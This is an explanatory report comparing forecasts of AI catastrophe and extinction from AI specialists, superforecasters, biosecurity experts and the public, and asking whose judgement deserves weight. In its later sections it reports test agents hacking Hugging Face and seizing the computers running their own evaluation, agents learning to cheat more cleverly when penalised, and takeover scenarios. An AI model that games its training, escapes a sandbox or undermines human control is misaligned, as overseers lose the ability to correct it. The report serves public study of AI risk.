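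A task that is very hard for any human organisation might not be for a system much more capable than people, and an analysis of three known dangers can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of. An AI that already controlled the world's industry would also not need to kill everyone quickly. People who expect AI to become that powerful will find the difficulty of killing everyone less reassuring than people who imagine something like a well-equipped terrorist group.

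### Biosecurity experts

If disease is the most plausible of the three routes, experts on biological threats have the most relevant knowledge. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

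The experts' median baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. If those annual risks stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and 14% at the higher one.

These figures are far more useful than a rank because the question has a date, a death toll and a condition that somebody can check. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, and the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe is roughly 8,000 times higher. Getting from the 1.5% to a probability of extinction would require an estimate of how often such an epidemic would grow to kill nearly everyone, which the experts did not give. The difference between the two medians may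 also not all be due to AI, because a world in which language models match top virologists would probably differ from the baseline in other ways, such as the price of laboratory equipment.

The biosecurity experts' estimates look lower than the MIT panel's 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 from people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks. A risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 7% over five years, and that is for a death toll only a tenth as large. However, the MIT figure also covered outcomes in which nobody died, so the comparison can't show that biosecurity experts are less worried than AI risk specialists about the same event.

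Another advantage of disputes about biological risk is that experiments can settle parts of them. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial to test whether access to language models helped novices do molecular biology in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk converged notably after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. Some of that convergence may have been conformity, because they received both kinds of information together.

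The respondents also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. That increase in danger is much smaller than the gain in laboratory skill, presumably because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught. AI researchers who see a model do well on a biology test may overlook these obstacles.

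### Weak institutions and compounding disasters

The death toll of a disaster depends heavily on how governments and other institutions respond, and risk professionals have little confidence in them where AI is concerned. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that respondents to a UN survey ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 risks for how well prepared multilateral institutions are. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that respondents also thought these institutions were better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing risks.

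In the AXA survey, 9% of the experts who put AI among their top risks thought that public authorities were well prepared for it. L'ADN gives earlier figures of 7% in 2023 and 11% in 2025, so three years of public debate and the European Union's AI Act seem to have done little to raise confidence. People who choose AI as a top risk are likely to be pessimistic about it, but the experts' confidence was hardly higher for climate change, at 13%, so much of the low confidence may be general distrust of governments.

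Poor preparation makes a catastrophe more likely, because hospitals, quarantines and food distribution save many lives. It probably matters less for extinction, because a small community on a remote island doesn't depend on international aid to survive. The evidence from outside specialists therefore suggests a higher probability of very large disasters, but a lower probability that any of them would kill everyone.

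The World Economic Forum thinks AI differs from earlier technologies in its potential for cascading failures, in which harm in one area spreads to others. In one of its examples, an automated early-warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack, a rival's AI system responds, and the technical error starts a war within seconds. In another, mass unemployment feeds extremism while false information destroys trust in the institutions that would have to respond. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which grew out of expert meetings on AI and areas such as biosecurity and cyber operations, similarly describes AI as changing how other global risks emerge, spread and interact.

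If disasters make each other worse, studying them one at a time will underestimate the danger. A pandemic during a nuclear war would reach people who had already lost their hospitals and much of their food supply. The surveys are little help in judging how large this effect is. Respondents to the UN survey linked nearly every risk to every other, identifying 705 of the 756 possible one-way connections among 28 risks. The strongest link was between geopolitical tension and large-scale war, which most people would already have expected.

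Compounding also makes it unclear which disasters to attribute to AI. If an AI system's mistake started a nuclear war that killed a billion people, an AI safety researcher would probably call it an AI catastrophe, while a nuclear specialist might call it a nuclear war caused by a new kind of false alarm. The two could agree on the probability of such a war and still give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

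## Studies that put the same questions to AI specialists and to others

Comparing surveys of AI researchers with surveys of other risk professionals shows little about how far they disagree, because the two groups answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and superforecasters the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, in a 2022 tournament and, since 2025, in a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In both, the experts gave an AI catastrophe a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but the gap was much wider in 2022.

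### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar swaps these two totals but also reports answers about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the swap must be a mistake.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who led the research, described how the tournament recruited experts. The organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. The organisers took more AI experts than climate experts because they had more questions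 about AI. Thirty AI experts answered the question on AI catastrophe. The tournament also had 14 nuclear experts and 15 people who worked on existential risk in general.

Karger calls this a convenience sample of experts who were willing to spend four months on the project. Their backgrounds may also have differed from those of the machine-learning authors in AI Impacts' surveys. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

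The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some of them several pages long, so that people who disagreed would at least be disagreeing about the same event. Everyone then forecast the main risks in four stages:

1. Each person gave a private forecast before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could revise their answers.
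3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which discussed the questions again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants also explained their reasoning in writing, producing more than five million words, and won cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments the most useful. The published medians are from the end of the four months of discussion. They are mostly close to what people thought at the start, because few changed their minds, but the AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%.

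Paying people for accuracy was harder. For questions about the next few years, the organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* expects an extra penalty of (*q* − *p*)², which is zero only if *q* equals *p*.

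Such a rule gives participants almost no reason to be careful about small probabilities. Stating 60% when you believe 50% worsens your expected score by 0.01, while stating 3% when you believe 0.4% worsens it by about 0.0007. *The Extinction Tournament* makes a similar point in defence of the results: with so little at stake, participants had no real motive to distort their answers. But they also had little financial motive to work out whether they believed 0.4% or 3%.

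For questions about 2050 and 2100, participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers paid them only for the two predictions. They had earlier tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon be settled. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers forecast about as well as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people paid for neither. However, the headline figures for AI are the participants' own probabilities, for which they were not directly paid.

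### The gap on AI and on other risks

The AI experts and the superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, over the nearest dates. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. For extinction by 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a difference of about 37-fold, and for 2100 the difference was about eightfold. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, so the 200-fold difference amounts to only about 0.02 percentage points.

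The tournament's estimates for 2100 show whether AI was a special case. The experts in the table's AI and nuclear war rows are specialists in each row's subject, while those in the other rows come from all fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
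| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9.05% | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 | 5.0 |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that, in percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the table shows that they were closer still on extinction from natural causes. Measured as a ratio, their disagreement about extinction was almost as large for nuclear war as for AI. Karger says the right measure depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of lives at stake should look at the ratio, because an eightfold difference in probability produces an eightfold difference in expected deaths. Someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed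 level, such as 5%, should look at the percentages.

Biological risks fall in between. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts put the chance of a very deadly natural pandemic by 2100 at 8%, and the superforecasters put it at 4%. The paper notes that history would suggest about 20% if medicine had not improved. The groups disagreed more about engineered pandemics, for which there is no comparable history. The superforecasters gave an engineered pathogen a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. These two figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens at length could spread dangerous information.

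The two groups therefore agreed most on risks for which they could count past events. Karger had thought that the experts might be worse at handling small probabilities, which would have made them overestimate every risk. Their estimate for natural extinction was almost identical to the superforecasters', which counts against this explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because even participants who were poor at judging small probabilities could have looked up published estimates for asteroid impacts.

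Participants in the tournament who gave a high probability for AI risk also tended to give high probabilities for nuclear and biological risks. Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is, which would explain part of the gap on AI without any disagreement about AI itself. But the same pattern would appear if people expected AI to make wars and pandemics more likely, and the tournament's results don't show which explanation is right.

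The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times more likely to cause extinction. Their medians imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that the difference may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

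### Experts in other fields

The 6% for extinction from any cause is the median answer of 80 experts from all the tournament's fields, so about 40 of them answered 6% or more. Only about 30 of the 80 were AI specialists, so at least ten of those answers came from experts in other fields. The true number is probably much higher, since half the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% or less.

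Nuclear war is unlikely to explain most of those answers, because even the nuclear specialists gave it only a 0.55% chance of causing extinction. The most likely explanation is that many experts from other fields also thought AI was far more dangerous than the superforecasters did. If so, the divide in the tournament was partly between people who study large-scale dangers and people who forecast as a hobby or for a living, not just between people inside and outside AI.

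The 15 general existential-risk specialists agreed with one another more than any other group did. Nearly all their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 lay within a factor of 10 to 100 of one another, but their estimates for 2030 varied as much as the other groups' did. They come from a small field and may have read the same books and talked to one another for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

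### Disagreement within each group

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were much lower. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' highest estimate was about ten billion times their lowest.

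The differences among the very lowest estimates matter less than they seem to. People who answer 0.0001% and 0.0000001% probably both mean that it won't happen, and neither would behave differently if they swapped answers. The AI experts' spread, from 0.1% to near certainty, matters much more, because someone at the bottom of that range could reasonably treat AI as one danger among many, while someone at the top should put it ahead of almost everything else.

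The difference between the medians is probably not due to chance, even though individuals disagreed this much. A reader's comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the margins of error for extinction from any cause. The top of the 95% range for the median was only about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about three times the bottom for experts, while the medians themselves were six times apart. A different set of participants recruited in the same way would probably have shown a gap too, but this may not hold for experts who would never have volunteered.

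The participants who best predicted other people's answers were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave medians of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, while the top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82% and 0.088%. That expert group had only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them had known and argued with for years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were, though they could make that mistake and still be right about AI.

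### What each group expected from advanced AI

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The AI experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The AI experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. A gap of 12 or 14 years can make a large difference to the risk by 2050, but a much smaller one to the risk by 2100.

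The AI experts and the superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger sees this as an important reason for their disagreement about extinction. If AI spreads through the economy slowly and under regulation, people have time to notice problems and correct them.

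After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%, a little over twice as high. When asked instead to assume economic growth of more than 15% in a year, the experts gave 3% by 2100 and 5% by 2200, while the superforecasters gave 1% and 3%.

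These answers suggest that much of the disagreement concerns timing, but the wording of the questions makes them hard to interpret, and only 23 AI experts answered. According to Hadshar, the later questions asked for the probability of "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had already put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, with no assumption about AI. Some of the apparent rise from 0.225% could therefore come from including nuclear war and other causes unrelated to AI.

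The groups agreed much more when the organisers asked what to do. Asked to divide an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of each. They also divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. The experts again put AI first, but the superforecasters, when surveyed after the tournament, put it second to nuclear war. A superforecaster who thinks AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons can still want the next researcher to work on AI if too few people already do.

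### The public's answers

The organisers also put the main questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited online. The public's median probability was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger initially wondered whether the tournament had taught the organisers anything they could not have learned by asking random people on the internet.

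The resemblance disappeared when the researchers gave people examples of rare events to compare. With a list of eight or ten known probabilities, the median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. These people may have had no particular probability in mind and only wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely.

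As of Karger's 2024 interview, nobody had repeated this experiment with the experts or the superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected the effect to be smaller for both groups, because most experts had already formed an opinion and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would have cut a 3% estimate to well under 0.01%. If the effect were stronger for one group than the other, it would also change the ratio between their estimates.

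### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The panel that the institute launched in 2025 avoids some of the tournament's problems because it is much larger and asks people to answer surveys instead of debating for four months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), carried out in August and September that year, surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

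In the early waves, the organisers found no systematic differences between the forecasts of these four kinds of expert. This is some evidence that technical training alone does not change what people expect from AI. If computer scientists and economists give similar answers, the panel's exact mix of professions should not matter much.

That finding may not apply to catastrophe, though. The early waves covered AI's progress and its effects on science, work and the economy. In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers said that later waves would include some questions on risk. In the tournament, people with similar expectations about AI's progress gave very different probabilities of extinction, so the four professions could agree about progress and still disagree about extinction.

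The risk questions came in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Like the tournament, it asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same threshold for deaths. The medians from the two studies were:

| Study | Deadline | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| 2022 tournament | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| 2022 tournament | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
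| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | 2050 | 2% | 0.88% | 2.3 |
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 | 2100 | 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 |

Almost all the change in the ratio comes from the experts, whose median for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%, while the superforecasters' median hardly moved, from 2.13% to 2.4%. The experts are also the group whose membership changed most. In 2022 they were about thirty people who had volunteered for a long tournament on existential risk. In LEAP they are a much larger group that includes economists and policy researchers, many of whom have probably never worked on catastrophic risk. This change in membership could have lowered the experts' median even if nobody changed their mind during four years of progress in AI.

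The procedures also differed. The tournament's figures followed months of argument with opponents, while LEAP's came from a survey. Wave 9 specified a catastrophe "directly caused by AI", which might exclude a war or pandemic in which AI played only a part. It also included questions about scenarios of slow and rapid progress, which may have affected how people thought about the overall risk. The deadlines were closer too. By June 2026, less than five years remained before the end of 2030, compared with more than eight during the tournament.

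The superforecasters' answer for 2030 was ten times higher in 2026 than before, even though there was less time left for a catastrophe to happen. They may have become more worried about the near future after seeing how fast AI improved. But the answers came from different panels, and both numbers are so small that a few people rounding differently could account for much of the change.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a few of the tournament's forecasters the same question again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their estimates. This is weak evidence about views in 2026, but it does not support the idea that the groups were already converging.

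### Smaller disasters

The order of the groups changed when the question concerned a much smaller event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the report on LEAP's Wave 9, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Saeri and colleagues used the same damage threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome, so LEAP's forecasts of a major harm event and the MIT panel's forecasts of a catastrophe can refer to the same cyberattack.

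Superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe therefore don't come from a belief that AI is harmless. They thought a harm event about 80 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by the same date, while the experts thought it 31 times as likely. The groups disagree about how likely a serious accident or attack is to escalate until it kills hundreds of millions of people.

Both groups thought that if such an event happened by 2050, it had an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Combined with the overall probabilities, that implies about a one-in-three chance by 2035. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

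In 2022 the public gave extinction a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but in 2026 it gave a disaster that kills 50 people only half the probability the superforecasters did. The samples and questions differed, but the contrast suggests that the public distinguishes less sharply than the superforecasters between a disaster of that size and one that kills everyone.

### Slow and rapid progress

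Wave 9 also asked how the danger depended on the speed of AI development. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were:

| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
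| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median probability by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This fivefold difference is more than twice as large as the one between experts and superforecasters in the same survey. The experts' overall median of 5% also gives a rough idea of which scenario they expected. A person who gave these median answers and thought only slow or rapid progress was possible would have to give the rapid scenario a weight *w* such that 2 + 8*w* = 5, which makes *w* 37.5%. The answers for 2030 and 2050 imply about 25%. Respondents could also expect something in between, and the three medians may belong to different people, so this shows only that the experts as a group were not counting on rapid progress.

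In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious harm. Some expected early disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

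With rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Even with a shared definition, the experts did not fully agree about which deaths to attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a larger share argued that it would play some part in almost any future disaster, so a catastrophe without AI was becoming hard to imagine. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as serious dangers whatever happened with AI.

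## The case for trusting AI specialists most

AI specialists' judgement can deserve the most weight even if they aren't good forecasters. If AI ever kills people on a vast scale, the cause will probably be the systems' goals, which depend on how companies train them. The people who train them see the results first, while nuclear experts, epidemiologists and superforecasters mostly learn about them later from papers and news reports.

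### What people who train AI know

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it, without being able to do it oneself. Collins spent many years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. He could not have built a detector, but in a later test physicists could not reliably tell his written answers to technical questions from a fellow physicist's. A superforecaster who reads about AI for a four-month tournament may acquire some interactional expertise, but has far less time to do so than Collins had.

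In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes how experts can go wrong when they judge questions outside their own field. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Such trespassers keep the confidence they earned in their own field, and often know too little about the new one to notice their mistakes. On this view, a nuclear strategist who dismisses the idea that an AI system could deceive its makers is trespassing.

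Paul Christiano's argument for worrying about AI draws on knowledge of how AI agents are trained. Christiano helped invent a training method behind modern chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In three public lectures that November, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that companies train AI agents to get high scores, which teaches them to cheat where cheating works. When developers penalise the cheating, the agents sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A much more capable agent might undermine human control for the same reason.

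In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks a real takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also see humans as obstacles and aim for complete control. A nuclear strategist can follow this argument but, unlike someone who runs experiments on AI models, can't independently judge how often penalties backfire or whether better models make the problem worse. AI specialists also have a better record of predicting AI's results on benchmark tests.

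Some of the evidence never reaches outsiders, so even the best superforecasters cannot take it into account. On 10 November Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress at about two in three, up from one in two only two months earlier, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reached a similar conclusion after examining private data at Anthropic for weeks, but could not publish their results.

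Secrecy also makes the specialists harder to trust, because rival experts cannot check what they say. The insiders' advantage may not last, either. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that in October 2026 Christiano predicted humans will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow. Developers would then depend on AI systems to check other AI systems, and would know the results only second-hand.

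### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A second argument for listening to AI specialists is that some of them have made sacrifices to give their warnings. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He still holds shares in OpenAI, where he worked before.

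In his most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The claim includes no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 1% could agree with it. He added that many senior people choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. If he is right, public statements from AI companies understate how worried their staff are.

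On 9 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) adds that Hubinger sees little extinction risk in present chatbots and worries about what self-improving AI could lead to. Saying such things about one's own employer is awkward, but it was probably a smaller sacrifice than Coxon's resignation, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution.

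Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 9 September 2026 the BBC asked him whether he put the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years above 10%. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he answered that the interviewer's figure of 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. In his opinion, anyone who counts on the chance being only 1% is making a serious mistake.

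A month later Hinton told the Guardian that the chance of extinction was 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Someone forecasting precisely would be unlikely to give 10% for one decade and hardly more for several. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected that a number does not become scientific just because a scientist says it. Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. Hinton largely concedes Huang's point, since his warning does not depend on the exact number.

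Christiano's estimates are harder to compare because they are for different events. They appear in Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023), Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), the November lectures, Dir.bg's Bulgarian report *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), and Zvi Mowshowitz's notes *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

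| Date | Event | Period or condition | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | No deadline | 10–20% | Fortune |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year | 4% | Christiano's statement |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years | 15% | Christiano's statement |
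| November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% | Christiano and Wiblin |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI stops people living normal lives | Within one year | About 20% | Dir.bg |
| November 2026 | AI powerful enough to overthrow the government exists | Within one year, if development does not slow | About 33% | Mowshowitz |

The one-year figure from November is five times the one from September, but it covers a broader event, which includes people whose lives are disrupted by the side effects of a conflict with AI as well as people whom AI kills or enslaves. Christiano became more worried about the pace of progress in those two months, so some of the increase may be real. In the lectures he gave no number for his main claim, that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He said he had no quantitative model or set of similar past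 events to work from, and that any number would be a subjective opinion.

Even Christiano's September estimates are far above those of most people who study AI. The experts on the LEAP panel gave a median of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Christiano's 15% is for an AI takeover, which might kill fewer people. But he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and the difference in definition could hardly explain such a large gap.

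Christiano says he owns no OpenAI shares, but not all the pressures on him are financial. In the discussion below his statement, he confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard departure agreement, which restricted criticism of the company. One critic argued that ties to OpenAI have led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another reader found the statement unusually stark for him. If board members and employees have reasons to tone down what they say, their public warnings deserve more weight.

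Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he means what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, draws this distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), accepting Coxon as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think but not as an authority on whether AI will cause extinction. Warnings can also bring benefits, such as donations to safety groups or rules that keep out a company's competitors.

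### How AI specialists trespass too

Ballantyne points out that many questions need evidence and methods from more than one field, and extinction from AI is one of them. An AI specialist who estimates its probability has to judge how armies, governments and health services would respond, and people learn little about these from building AI. Marcus complains that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work. He also says he has never seen them explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone.

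Experience in assessing warnings about earlier technologies may also be relevant, and few AI researchers have it. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, is by two writers who claim no expertise in AI but have spent much of their careers assessing environmentalists' predictions that technology would lead to catastrophe. They have learned to examine each step on the supposed path to disaster, and they find that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit.

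The critics also make judgements outside their expertise. The Breakthrough writers see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, which is partly a technical judgement about AI, and Marcus is not a military expert. A defender of the specialists can also argue that the strength of armies and health services matters only if the AI is weak enough for them to stop it. People who know the technology are better placed to judge how strong AI might become.

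This reply works only for the parts of the question that AI specialists know most about, such as how capable AI will become and what aims training will give it. They know much less about whether such a system could kill everyone. Suppose two people agree that AI has a 10% chance of seizing control this century, but one thinks a takeover would lead to extinction eight times in ten and the other thinks one time in ten. Their estimates of the risk of extinction will then be 8% and 1%. That eightfold gap is about as large as the one between AI experts and superforecasters in 2022, and it comes entirely from disagreement about what would happen after a takeover.

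Knowing how to train a model would help a little with the remaining disagreement, because how an AI treated people after taking over would depend on the goals it had learned. But it wouldn't help anyone judge whether survivors could hide, grow food or avoid infection. Christiano's lectures mostly stay within AI specialists' expertise, because his main claim is about takeover. The case for deferring to AI specialists is therefore stronger for the chance of losing control than for the chance of extinction.

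### Which specialists to trust

Even on loss of control, AI researchers with similar credentials disagree. Yann LeCun says he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He is not concerned about the Hugging Face attack either. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that OpenAI had badly designed the sandboxes (closed environments) meant to contain them.

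LeCun and Christiano both blame the developers' choices for the attack. LeCun thinks competent engineers could easily have prevented it. Christiano thinks the usual way of training agents encourages such behaviour, and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Both men have extensive contributory expertise, but it has not settled their disagreement.

Richard Sutton is another eminent researcher who takes a less fearful view. He shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the kind of training that worries Christiano. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, Sutton compares AI systems to children, whom people should teach rather than control, and warns that treating AI as an enemy could make it resist. He gives no probability of extinction in the interview, so it does not show that he puts the risk near zero. He is optimistic even though he thinks human-level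 AI could come soon, giving it a one-in-four chance of arriving within five years and an even chance within 15.

Other specialists are just as divided. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), five experts answered that question, and three said no. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said on 23 October 2026 that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Someone who decides to trust AI researchers still has to choose which ones, and that choice largely determines how likely they will think extinction is.

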